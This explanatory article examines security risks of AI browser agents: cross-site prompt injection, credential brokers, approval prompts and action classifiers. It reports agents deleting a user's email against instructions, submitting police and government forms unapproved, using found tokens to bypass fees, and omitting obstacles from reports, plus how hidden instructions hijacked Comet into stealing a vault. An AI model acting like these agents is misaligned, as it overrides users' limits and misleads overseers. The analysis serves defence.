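Zenity told OpenAI about both attacks on January 11, 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged "meaningful risks" on February 17. Zenity says there is no patch because the weakness comes from an agent browser's basic function of reading pages and acting on them. Atlas stopped working in August, days after publication. ChatGPT's Chrome extension also works through the user's existing logins, but Zenity's account covers only Atlas, so it is unclear how the extension would have handled the attacks.

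### How an agent crosses between websites

Zenity's website had no connection to WhatsApp or Amazon. Browsers normally prevent a script on one site from reading another site's pages, under a rule from the mid-1990s called the same-origin policy. This is why people can safely keep a bank account and an unfamiliar forum open in neighbouring tabs.

The same-origin policy stops a page from reading another site's content, but does not always stop it from making the browser send that site a request with the user's cookies attached. Attackers used this gap for cross-site request forgery, in which a page secretly submits a form, such as a money transfer at the user's bank. Websites responded by putting an unpredictable value in each genuine form. A hostile page cannot read the form to get the value, so the bank rejects the forged request.

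An agent gets around both protections without breaking either. After reading the attacker's page, it opens the real Amazon page as the customer would, so the cookies are valid and the form contains the right value. The attacker's instruction enters the model's message list as text, and the agent acts on it with the user's access, so no script has to cross from one site to the other. The same-origin policy still protects against ordinary hostile pages, but its designers did not plan for software that legitimately works on every site at once.

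The University of Sydney (2025) described this risk nine days after Atlas launched. In its example, a script on a shopping site tricks the agent into switching to an open banking tab and submitting a transfer. Zenity did not try this with a bank, and a bank may ask for further proof before it moves money. The agent also needs an open banking session, so signing out of the bank before starting the agent removes the easiest way into the account.

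### The deletion of Summer Yue's email

An OpenClaw agent began deleting the email of Summer Yue, director of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta Superintelligence Labs, with no attacker involved. The agent had managed a low-stakes test inbox well for weeks, so Yue connected it to her main inbox in February 2026. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to".

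The agent deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026). Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. She wrote on X that she had watched it "speedrun deleting your inbox" (Fortune, 2026).

Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* says the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* records only an attempt to delete them.

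According to Yue, the agent lost her instruction during compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the message list approaches that limit, the runtime replaces the older part with a shorter summary. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the model no longer has access to it. In Yue's case, the summary would have kept the task of sorting the inbox but omitted the instruction to wait. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) links the failure to the volume of data the agent was processing.

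That would also explain why the trial had gone well. A small inbox may never fill the message list enough to trigger compaction, so weeks of good behaviour there were little evidence of how the agent would handle a large one.

Compaction does not fully explain why the agent carried on after Yue repeatedly told it to stop, since those commands were new. The runtime may not have passed them to the model until a batch of deletions had finished. A stop command sent as a chat message works only if the agent reads and obeys it, while ending the program on the Mac mini did not require the agent's cooperation.

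Yue's rule existed only as a sentence in the message list. After that sentence was gone, the agent still had the permission to delete that her mail service had given it. Asking an agent to remember a rule protects the owner less than giving it access that does not include deletion, or having separate software hold each deletion until the owner approves it (covered in a later section).

### Forms that Claude submitted without approval

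Agents have also sent statements that nobody approved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. The Russian technology site iXBT describes three cases in *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026).

The most serious-sounding incident began with a task that involved interacting with random web pages. Claude found a Philadelphia police form for tips about an unsolved murder and submitted a message saying it might have seen a person connected with the case. Claude gave no name or contact details, and the message was marked as spam and never reached investigators. If a similar agent had filled in its owner's name, the police would have had a false statement that appeared to come from the owner.

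In another test, Claude was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, so Claude opened the real form on its website and submitted it. In the third case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had instructions to stop before the final confirmation but submitted the form several times. It had expected another screen after it pressed the button.

The Haiku case is probably the closest to everyday use. Some shops and booking sites show a summary before they accept an order, while others accept it at the first click. An agent trying to stop before the last step can still place the order if it guesses wrong about which step is last, and a firmer instruction to stop would not fix that.

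Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the hacking incidents it disclosed earlier in the year. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic notified them. It cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could trust the safeguards, and it built automatic detectors for this behaviour. The detectors blocked all the reported cases in a test, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result does not show how many new ones the detectors would catch.

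Anthropic sees a common pattern in these incidents. When a task is impossible or a tool fails, the model may look for a workaround when it should stop and report the problem.

### Credentials the agent found for itself

Some of those workarounds involve credentials. An agent that can read a project folder or a mailbox may find a key its owner never meant it to use. If it uses the key, it gains authority that nobody gave it, even though no secret reaches a stranger. For example, a user might ask an agent to correct a price in an online shop, using an account that can only propose changes. If the agent finds the administrator's password in an old email and publishes the new price itself, the shop's records will show the administrator as the person who made the change.

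Anthropic has tested for something close to this by running its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, an isolated environment, that it had deliberately weakened. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files that Anthropic had placed outside the sandbox.

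| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

These rates are a poor guide to how often a model would do this in ordinary use. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping the sandbox, so a model that respected the boundary had to leave the task undone. The figures also combine credentials with other files. The rates are more useful for comparing models, and the fall from 39% to 3.1% in one model line is far too large to be due to chance. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, about four scenarios in 1,800, is too small to mean much.

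The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was in a test, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The result matters beyond the specialist organisations that can get Mythos, because Fable, which is open to all users, is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

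At least one case happened outside a sandbox. According to iXBT, Claude was trying to get data that a government agency charged for. It found a way to request an access token through a public part of the agency's website, then queried the database directly. Nobody had given Claude the token or permission to avoid the fee. If a customer's agent did this, the agency might well hold the customer responsible. A later section covers whether an agent may lawfully enter a site at all.

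Developers also describe this wider pattern of behaviour in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. In its June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic says the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that the model recognised these actions as transgressive while it took them. If that is right, clearer rules would not have been enough, because the model already understood the rules it had.

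Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model is much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed its limits. This claim is based on thousands of simulated scenarios, and the announcement says the testing still has limitations.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026), quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests, especially on agent tasks, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. A user who reads "the price is corrected" may therefore not learn that the agent first lacked permission to change it.

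### Proving which actions were the agent's

When an agent makes a wrong purchase or sends a wrong message, the service's log normally shows the user's account, and often the user's own browser and internet address. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the Atlas agent as clicking and typing in the browser "just as you would". In a dispute, the user therefore has to show that the agent acted and that they had not asked it to.

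Zenity's Amazon order shows how hard that could be. Amazon would have a record of a signed-in customer who filled a basket, entered a new address and asked Rufus to buy the goods. The written request to Rufus would look like further proof of consent.

Access through a connector leaves a better record, because the token identifies the agent's software. However, the record still does not show whether the action resulted from the owner's request, a hidden instruction or the model's mistake.

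The user's best evidence of what the agent did is usually the runtime's log. If it records each tool call and its time, the user can match the calls against the service's activity history. The log should also include the user's request and the text the agent read beforehand, since a list of clicks doesn't show where an instruction came from. Keeping these logs is a risk, because they can contain private messages and passwords that an infostealer would collect.

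The agent's own explanation is much weaker evidence. Anthropic warns that a model's account of its actions does not reliably show why it took them, and a summary can omit what went wrong. In Zenity's test, Rufus told the supposed customer that an Xbox would arrive on Monday, although the order was for a tablet.

A service has reason to doubt a user who says an agent made a post or purchase, because someone who regrets one could falsely blame an agent. A log stored on the user's computer may not prove who acted, since the user, the agent or malware could have changed it. Records held by the company that runs the agent would be harder for the user to alter, but the user then depends on that company to keep them and hand them over. If the agent has its own account at the service, its actions appear there under a separate name. That works for a shared calendar or a code repository, but a shop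 or a bank may offer only the customer's own login.

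## Signing in without showing the model the password

When a shop or bank offers only the customer's own login, the agent has to use it, but the model doesn't have to read the password. A credential broker is software that holds the password and signs in for the agent. The password manager 1Password first built one for agents that work in a remote browser. On July 16, 2026, it launched 1Password for Claude, which works in the user's own browser. Until then, according to *1Password for Claude* (Cohen and Culea, 2026), a user whose agent reached a login page had to either give it the password or stop and do the task themselves.

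### How 1Password for Claude works

If the user in the hotel example had this broker, the sign-in would go as follows, according to 1Password.

1. **Pairing.** The Claude desktop app connects to the 1Password desktop app once. 1Password uses the operating system's signature check to confirm that the program is genuine, that it comes from Anthropic and that it is on a list of approved partners. The user then confirms the connection. 1Password rejects requests from any other program.
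2. **Session identity.** Each time Claude starts a new agent session, 1Password issues cryptographic keys for that session alone. Every later request must prove that it comes from a session holding those keys, and one session cannot see the logins released to another.
3. **Request.** At the hotel's login page, Claude names the site and can add a short reason. 1Password treats all of this as an untrusted claim. It uses the claim only to look for matching logins and displays it as plain text, so the wording cannot release a password or imitate one of 1Password's own windows.
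4. **Approval.** 1Password shows the user which login it is about to release. The user can approve it, choose another or refuse.
5. **Filling.** The desktop app sends the approved login through an encrypted channel to 1Password's browser extension. Claude stops reading the page, and the extension fills in the login only if the page matches a website saved with it.
6. **Submission.** The extension submits the form and checks that the submission went through. By the time Claude looks again, the password has left the page. If the submission fails, the extension clears every value before Claude resumes.
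7. **Disposal.** The extension deletes its copy of the login when Claude signals that the task is complete, when the browser closes, or after nine hours at most.

For each approved login, Claude sees the title, the user name or email address, and the saved websites. Otherwise it learns only whether each step succeeded. Engadget's *1Password will let you hand your data security over* reports that agents never receive the user name, which contradicts 1Password's own description of the Claude version.

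The address check in step 5 may be the most useful part of the sign-in process against phishing. If a hidden instruction sent Claude to a copy of the hotel's site at another address, the extension would not fill in the password, even if the copy had fooled both Claude and the user. But the user can weaken this protection by changing the saved web address to match the sign-in page, which 1Password advises when the right login doesn't appear. On a fake page, this would add the attacker's site to the login's saved addresses.

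The nine-hour limit matters because one of the other ways to end access relies on Claude signalling that it has finished, which an agent under an attacker's control might never do. Many people also leave their browser open all day. Nine hours is generous for a task like changing a booking, which takes a few minutes. However, the extension keeps its copy encrypted and only in memory, so malware that only searches the disk would not find it, unlike the plain-text keys in early versions of OpenClaw.

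### What the broker does not cover

1Password for Claude is in beta and works only on a Mac, according to Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*. It fills in user names, passwords and the one-time codes that 1Password generates itself. It does not support passkeys or payment cards, and "Sign in with Google" buttons may not work.

The hotel in the example emails its code, so the code is not in 1Password. Someone still has to fetch it from the mailbox, and if the agent does that, the code enters the model's message list as before. Another limitation is that the broker does not support passkeys, so every account it can open accepts a password, perhaps with a code that an attacker could relay.

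On October 22, 1Password announced a version for other companies' agents. Mynavi News' *1Password、AIにパスワードを渡さずログイン AIエージェント向け連携機能を発表* (2026) reports that it was to reach Meta's Muse and SpaceXAI's Grok Bot first, then OpenAI's ChatGPT Work and others. The Claude version requires a new approval for each session, but 1Password says that how often the user has to approve access may vary by integration.

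These are the company's descriptions of its own design, and no outside test of it seems to have been published. The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords* concluded at launch that the design's resistance to prompt injection "remains to be seen".

### Typing the password into the chat

The simplest alternative is to give the agent the password. The password then stays in the message list, and a hidden instruction could get the model to send it to an attacker. The attacker could sign in from another computer long after the agent has stopped, and try the same password on other sites.

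The SCAM benchmark, which 1Password (2026) introduced in February, tests how well models protect credentials that they handle themselves. It gives agents ordinary work, such as scanning an inbox and filling in login forms, with phishing attempts mixed in. 1Password reports that the safest model scored 92% and the least safe 35%. Every model made at least one critical mistake, meaning one that would have leaked passwords, lost money or compromised a system in real use.

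Jason Meller of 1Password told Help Net Security (*1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials*) that every leading model can identify a phishing page when asked. The same models could still fall for the page while doing another task. When 1Password gave them a 1,200-word document on how to think about threats, their total critical mistakes fell from 65 to 2.

That is a large improvement, but 1Password wrote both the document and the test, so the gain may be smaller against attacks its staff did not think of. 1Password also sells the alternative, which is keeping the password away from the model. Even so, two critical mistakes are a reason to take that approach, since one leak can be enough to lose an account.

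### Taking over at the login page

Many agents can pause while the user signs in. In Chrome, the user clicks "Take over task", signs in and then gives the task back to Gemini, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. Pausing keeps the password from the model as long as the agent stops reading the page during the login. It also works with passkeys and hardware keys, which the 1Password broker does not support.

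The user has to be present to type a password by hand, but also to approve a request from 1Password's broker. The broker mainly saves typing and adds the address check. Someone typing a password on a page the agent has opened might not notice that the address is wrong.

Google Password Manager also acts as a broker. With the user's permission, it signs Gemini in to a site without sharing the password. Google keeps a list of sites where Gemini can sign in automatically, and the user can remove a site at any time. A standing permission is more convenient than approving each session, but a hijacked agent could use it when the user isn't watching.

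After sign-in, all these methods leave the agent with an open session, in which it can do whatever the website lets the customer do.

### Limited tokens

An access token issued through a connector can limit what the agent does after sign-in, which neither a broker nor a takeover does. In November 2026, Anthropic added a feature that lets Claude analyse a user's bank and card accounts. Its access is read-only, according to MacRumors' *1Password for Claude Lets AI Log In Without Seeing Your Passwords* (2026). A hijacked agent therefore could not use the connection to transfer money, but it could read the user's balances and transactions, and leak them if it had a way to send data out.

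Cohen and Culea give the example of a small business owner who asks Claude for a summary of revenue from the payment company Stripe. With the broker, the owner approves the Stripe login and Claude opens the dashboard. The task only requires reading data, but the session may also let Claude issue refunds or change where Stripe sends the money. A token that could only read sales figures would suit this task much better.

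A token helps only if the service offers one with suitable limits, and many shops and hotels have no connector. A token's limits also don't apply if the agent can reach the same account through a signed-in browser.

Attackers can also steal tokens from the companies that hold them, so whoever stores a connector's token has to protect it, even if the model never sees it. In June 2026, LastPass, another password manager, confirmed that an attacker had exposed customer data in its sales system. The attacker had stolen access tokens from Klue, an outside company whose software connected to that system, according to ThaiCERT's *LastPass Confirms Customer CRM Data Exposure Following Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

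The table compares what an attacker could get by hijacking an agent under each arrangement.

| How the agent gets access | Does the model see the password? | What a hijacked agent could still obtain |
|---|---|---|
| The user types the password into the chat | Yes | The password, and everything in the account |
| The user takes over at the login page | No, if the agent stops reading the page | Everything the open session allows |
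| A broker signs in | No | Everything the open session allows, and possibly a new session with any login approved for the task |
| A connector uses a limited token | No, because the agent doesn't need one | Only the data and actions that the token covers |

### The risks that 1Password accepts

1Password lists four risks that its integration with Claude does not remove. The first is a compromised computer. Malware running with the user's rights can interfere with the broker, so the broker does not protect against an infostealer already on the machine.

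A compromised partner app is another risk. After pairing, 1Password relies on the Claude app to report its agent sessions accurately. An attacker who controlled the app could request logins, but the user would still have to approve each release.

The same protection would have to work if the Claude app were genuine but following a stranger's orders, as in the Dispatch attack. The signature check would succeed because it identifies the program making the request, not the person directing it. The user would see a normal prompt from Claude, perhaps with a plausible reason. The prompt would be easy to accept in the middle of a real task, though suspicious if the user had asked for nothing. The next section covers how carefully people read such requests.

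The destination website is the third risk. Once the extension fills in the form, the site and any script running on the page can read the password. 1Password says elsewhere that an attacker who controls a page can take whatever the user fills in there. A malicious script keeps running while Claude is paused, and the address check does not help if the attacker has compromised the genuine site. Submitting the form immediately gives a script less time to copy the password, but copying it takes very little time.

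1Password's fourth accepted risk is whatever the agent does after it has signed in. It leaves that to the safeguards of the agent's maker.

Users also have to trust 1Password itself. In November 2026, an attacker used an employee's GitHub account to copy source code and push malicious code to the company's backend services. That code downloaded the names, email addresses and account details of some customers, according to Help Net Security's *1Password breached through hijacked employee GitHub account, customer names and emails stolen* (2026). Customers keep their passwords in encrypted vaults, and 1Password says the attacker never had access to the vaults' contents or the keys that protect them.

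That is plausible, because 1Password is designed so that the company does not hold those keys. But the apps and browser extensions have to decrypt passwords on the customer's computer to use them. If an attacker put malicious code into those programs, encrypting the vault on the company's servers would not protect the passwords. 1Password reports that the apps and extensions kept working normally, and nothing published so far suggests that the attacker altered them.

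### The takeover of a 1Password vault through Comet

A password manager can increase the risk if an agent can operate it like any other program. In September 2025, Perplexity and 1Password announced that 1Password's extension would work in the Comet browser. When a customer worried that Comet would now have access to stored secrets, 1Password's community manager, 1P_Blake (2025), replied that Comet "doesn't get access to anything stored in 1Password".

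Zenity reported an attack to both companies less than two months later. According to Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, the attack began with hidden instructions in a calendar invitation. When the user asked Comet to deal with the meeting, Comet opened the user's vault on 1Password's website, read a stored user name and password, and sent them to the researchers.

In a second version, Comet changed the password for the whole 1Password account and sent the researchers the account's Secret Key. 1Password requires this long code, of which it has no copy, along with the password when someone signs in on a new device. The key is a strong defence against an outsider who has only stolen or guessed a password, but it did not help here because Comet was working inside an account that was already open.

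According to Zenity, the first version of the attack took one login, and the second gave the researchers what they needed to enter the 1Password account and read the rest. This is narrower than SC Media's report that Comet had stolen every password. If the user had set up a second factor for 1Password, the researchers could not have completed the takeover, but Comet could still have read logins from the open vault.

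The attack depended on two default settings. In Zenity's tests, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours, and while unlocked it signed the browser in to 1Password's website automatically. Comet could open the vault in the same way as the user, so it made little difference that, as the community manager said, 1Password did not share the vault with Perplexity.

### How Perplexity and 1Password responded

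On November 24, 1Password concluded that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in its product. Hall and Sen (2026), in *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, called it an "ecosystem-level risk" and said the attack did not bypass any of 1Password's security controls. They also pointed out that the extension cannot export a whole vault at once, but this gives little protection if an attacker can take over the account and open each item individually.

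1Password added a setting that turns off automatic sign-in to its website. It also recommended confirmation prompts for sensitive items such as credit cards and contact information, and noted that users could turn them on for logins too. Zenity Labs says the attack would have failed if the user had turned off automatic sign-in and turned on the prompts for logins. Neither protection was on by default when Zenity published its account.

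Perplexity improved its detection of hidden instructions and made Comet ask for confirmation more often before sensitive actions. It also let users block Comet from websites they choose. Zenity Labs considers blocking the strongest of the three measures because it works no matter which instructions the model follows. Blocking 1Password's website would have protected a user from the whole attack, but users have to block each site themselves.

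Zenity (2026) said in its March announcement of the findings that Perplexity had "addressed the underlying browser-side agent execution issue". But the technical account says attackers are likely to find new wording that gets past the improved detection, and that the integration's security still depends on users changing their settings.

### Hiding the password manager from the agent

1Password also introduced Agentic Mode when it launched 1Password for Claude. This mode restricts 1Password's extension while an agent controls the browser. The extension removes its suggestions, notifications and other controls from the agent's tab, so the agent cannot click them to fill in a login the user has not approved. The agent has to go through the approval process described above. The user cannot use the extension normally until the agent has finished.

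This addresses the main weakness that the Comet attack exploited, which was that an unlocked extension worked for the agent just as it did for the user. Agentic Mode is also on by default, even for people who haven't connected 1Password to Claude, so they don't need to know about the risk to be protected.

The protection starts only when the extension recognises a compatible agent. Cohen and Culea write that the extension supports other agents besides Claude, but they do not name them. In October, Mynavi News listed Perplexity among the companies whose agents 1Password planned to support later, so users of Perplexity's Comet browser should still change the settings that Zenity recommends.

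It is also unclear whether an agent could get into the vault through 1Password's website if the user has already signed in there in the same browser. Hiding the extension would not necessarily end that session. Signing out of the website before starting an agent, or blocking the agent from the site, avoids this risk.

### What an agent can do once it is signed in

A broker prevents the agent from disclosing the password, but not from misusing the session the password opens. If an attacker hijacks Claude after the broker has signed it in to the user's hotel account, they do not learn a password they could use from another computer or try on the user's other accounts. They can still have Claude cancel the booking, read the home address or charge the saved card.

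They may also be able to gain lasting access by changing the account's settings, such as the recovery email address, even though the original password stays secret.

Some sites ask for the password again before such a change. That normally stops someone who has only an open session, but it may not stop an agent with a broker. The extension keeps an approved login until the session ends, and the second password form is on the same website, so the address check would succeed. 1Password's documentation does not make clear whether the user would have to approve the second use. If no second approval is needed, the broker would fill in the password again and the agent could make the change.

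Digital Trends' *1Password lets Claude inside your accounts without handing over the keys* advises starting with a narrow task on a low-risk account. Users also need to sign out themselves. 1Password deletes its temporary copy of the login when the task finishes or the nine hours run out, but the hotel's session cookie stays valid until it expires or the user signs out.

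## Asking for approval, and letting a classifier approve

A broker does not limit what the agent does after signing in. The usual safeguard is to check each action before it runs. Users did this by answering approval prompts, but in 2026 Anthropic moved most of the checking to a second model.

### What each layer of permission covers

The Mac permissions that let an agent see and control the screen cover the whole desktop, so Cowork also asks permission for each application. It blocks investment, trading and cryptocurrency apps by default. Users can add other apps to a blocklist, and Cowork then denies access to them without asking. These limits matter because computer use has no sandbox between Claude and the user's applications, as Anthropic acknowledges.

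Claude in Chrome instead asks the user to approve websites. It cannot open adult sites or known piracy sites, but it can open financial sites if the user agrees, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. The August 2025 pilot also blocked financial sites, Tech2Geek reported. Anthropic still strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts, so its advice would usually be to refuse access to a bank's website.

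Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* adds rules for particular actions.

| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | Making purchases, creating accounts, handling card or ID data, following instructions from emails or web pages |
| Allowed only with explicit permission | Entering potentially sensitive information, authorising another app, changing permission settings, permanently deleting mail or files |
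| Depends on the mode the user has chosen | Most other clicks, typing and page visits |

Some of these prohibitions must be weaker than others. Ordinary software can block a listed website, but the ban on following instructions from emails depends on a model recognising those instructions. That ban does not always work, which is why prompt injection is still a problem.

The rules also change. In early August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibited permanent deletions, but it now lets the user approve them. That helps people who want their inbox tidied, but protection against unwanted deletions now depends on how the user responds to a prompt.

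There are three modes. "Manually approve", formerly "Ask before acting", requests approval for each action. "Automatically approve" uses the classifier, and "Skip all approvals", formerly "Act without asking", has no automatic check. Anthropic describes the last mode inconsistently, saying both that Claude never pauses to ask in it and that Claude needs explicit permission for sensitive actions in every mode. It would be unwise to rely on permission prompts appearing in that mode.

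Older versions of the side panel also offer plan approval. Claude lists the websites it expects to use and its approach. After the user agrees, Claude works within that plan and asks again only before sensitive actions. The newer panel, which runs as a Cowork session, doesn't offer plan approval, so in Chrome it remains available mainly to Enterprise customers who have not yet moved to the new panel. Claude Code also still offers it.

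### Why people approve almost everything

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably harmless.

An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

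The testers may have been less careful than on their own computers because they worked in a practice environment, where losing a file would not have harmed them. But the environment stayed the same throughout each session, so it does not easily explain why testers who had already answered many prompts refused less often. That pattern looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because there are too many.

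Many users avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to let nearly anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the action ran under automatic approval.

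Past approvals are a poor guide to what a user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to finish work rather than growing trust. A product that used those approvals to decide when to ask less often could end up permanently allowing actions that the user approved only because they were tired of being asked.

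Attentive people also disagree about what is risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Deleting an old folder may be routine for one owner and a disaster for another, so no prompt can be right for everyone.

### What the prompt leaves out

Even a careful user can judge only what the approval prompt shows. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys approval designs and finds that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. More informative displays, such as a preview of changes to a file, usually appear for rarer decisions. A short command can also start a long script, and a user who approves the command approves everything in the script without seeing it.

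In a browser, the approval prompt often depends on the agent's understanding of the page. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form by mistake when it expected another screen, so a prompt it wrote would have described a harmless click. An agent under an attacker's control could give a plausible reason for a harmful click. Approval also doesn't show that a person agreed if a script can press the button, as in the Dispatch attack.

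Watching the agent work is another way to catch mistakes, but it is demanding. Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative web pages, had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen. Their oversight helped, largely because they often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. However, this works only while someone is watching, and much of an agent's appeal is that it can work unattended.

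### Where plan approval falls short

People seem to take plans more seriously than individual permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those plan rejections are probably about how to do the work rather than safety, but someone who rejects a plan has presumably read it.

The weakness of approving a plan is that the user does so before the agent has read the material that might mislead it. A plan for answering today's mail, for example, cannot mention an instruction hidden in one of the messages.

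Plans can also be too broad. Permission to use Google Drive might let the agent find an invoice but also share every file with a stranger, as in Zenity's attack. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) raises the same problem with permissions that users set in advance, which may not fit a later situation. Several people in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than they expected without leaving the approved workspace.

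Zenity found that Claude in Chrome's "Ask before acting" mode did not reliably keep the agent within the plan the user had approved.

### How the action classifier works

In August 2026, Claude in Chrome gained a classifier that uses the same mechanism as Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced that mode in March as a research preview. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and Team plans in August, and Anthropic announced in October that most of its other apps would follow. It is also the default in Chrome's newer side panel.

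Anthropic designed the classifier mainly for agents that overstep while trying to help. In one case from its internal log, an agent got a sign-in error and began searching the computer for other access tokens. The classifier would block that search because the tokens might belong to a different task.

The check in Claude Code has these steps.

1. The software applies any rules the user has written to allow an action, refuse it or ask about it. It also lets the agent read files and edit those in the working folder, with a few exceptions.
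2. Most remaining actions go to the classifier, a separate language model. It receives the user's messages and the actions the agent has taken or proposes to take.
3. A fast filter answers yes or no without reasoning, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. If it finds no problem, the action runs.
4. If the filter objects, the model considers the same information again, this time reasoning before it decides.
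5. If the action is still blocked, Claude receives the reason and tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking for approval.

The classifier does not receive the agent's explanations, so a misled agent cannot argue to it that an action is safe. It also does not receive the web pages, emails and files the agent has read, so an attacker's text in them does not reach it. Anthropic found that including this material made the classifier worse at recognising overreach.

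The classifier never receives the pages and messages that the agent reads. If the agent proposes to cancel a particular booking, the classifier may therefore be unable to tell whether the booking number came from the hotel's website or the model invented it. A separate probe scans each page or message for signs of prompt injection and, if it finds any, adds a warning before the agent reads the text.

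The classifier compares each action with a list of dangerous actions, a shorter list of exceptions and the user's own words. An action is not authorised merely because it is related to the user's goal. In another case from Anthropic's log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Under the classifier's rules, the user had not authorised that choice.

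Anthropic says the classifier blocks by default any browser action that could send page content, cookies or credentials to another site. The classifier allows the agent to visit an address that the user named.

The classifier also treats limits such as "wait until I review" as reasons to block. But it finds those limits by rereading the conversation, so compaction can remove them. Summer Yue's agent reportedly lost her instruction to wait this way. Anthropic recommends writing a fixed rule when the user needs a guarantee.

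### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic measured false alarms on ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on real cases of overreach and on artificial attempts to steal data.

| Test | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
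| 1,000 artificial data thefts | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. That may be a sensible tradeoff, because users who got a false alarm on one in twelve actions would probably turn the classifier off. With only 52 cases, the true rate behind the 17% could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

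In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user had asked Claude to tidy up some proposed code changes but had not said that it could overwrite the project's history to do so. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that was worth its side effects.

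The classifier did far better than the paid testers in the experiment. It blocked 89% of the commands, including 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. Both let the command through in 110 sessions. Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used, so the result may depend on a fairly small set of dangers.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. A model also graded the harm.

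Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks on coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the project it was protecting, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the test used attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had studied.

All these figures come from programming work, and Anthropic has not published equivalent rates of false alarms and missed overreach for Chrome. The classifier could do better or worse there, because a command often specifies what it will delete or where it will send data, while a browser action may be only a click on a button.

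### A password-reset page under three kinds of approval

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise today's mail, and a hidden instruction in one message leads it to open an online shop's password-reset page. Nobody seems to have published a test of this exact case, but Anthropic's rules indicate what should happen.

Under manual approval, Claude asks before opening the shop's page. A user who reads the request should wonder what a shop has to do with a summary, but someone who has just approved a dozen requests may approve this one without reading it. If the user has already allowed all actions on the shop's website, the request might not appear.

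With plan approval, the plan for summarizing mail would normally list only the mail site, so Claude should ask before going to the shop. But if the user had asked it to "deal with" the mail, the plan might already include the shop because one message concerned a delivery. The reset page is on the shop's website, so the user would have approved access to it without expecting a reset.

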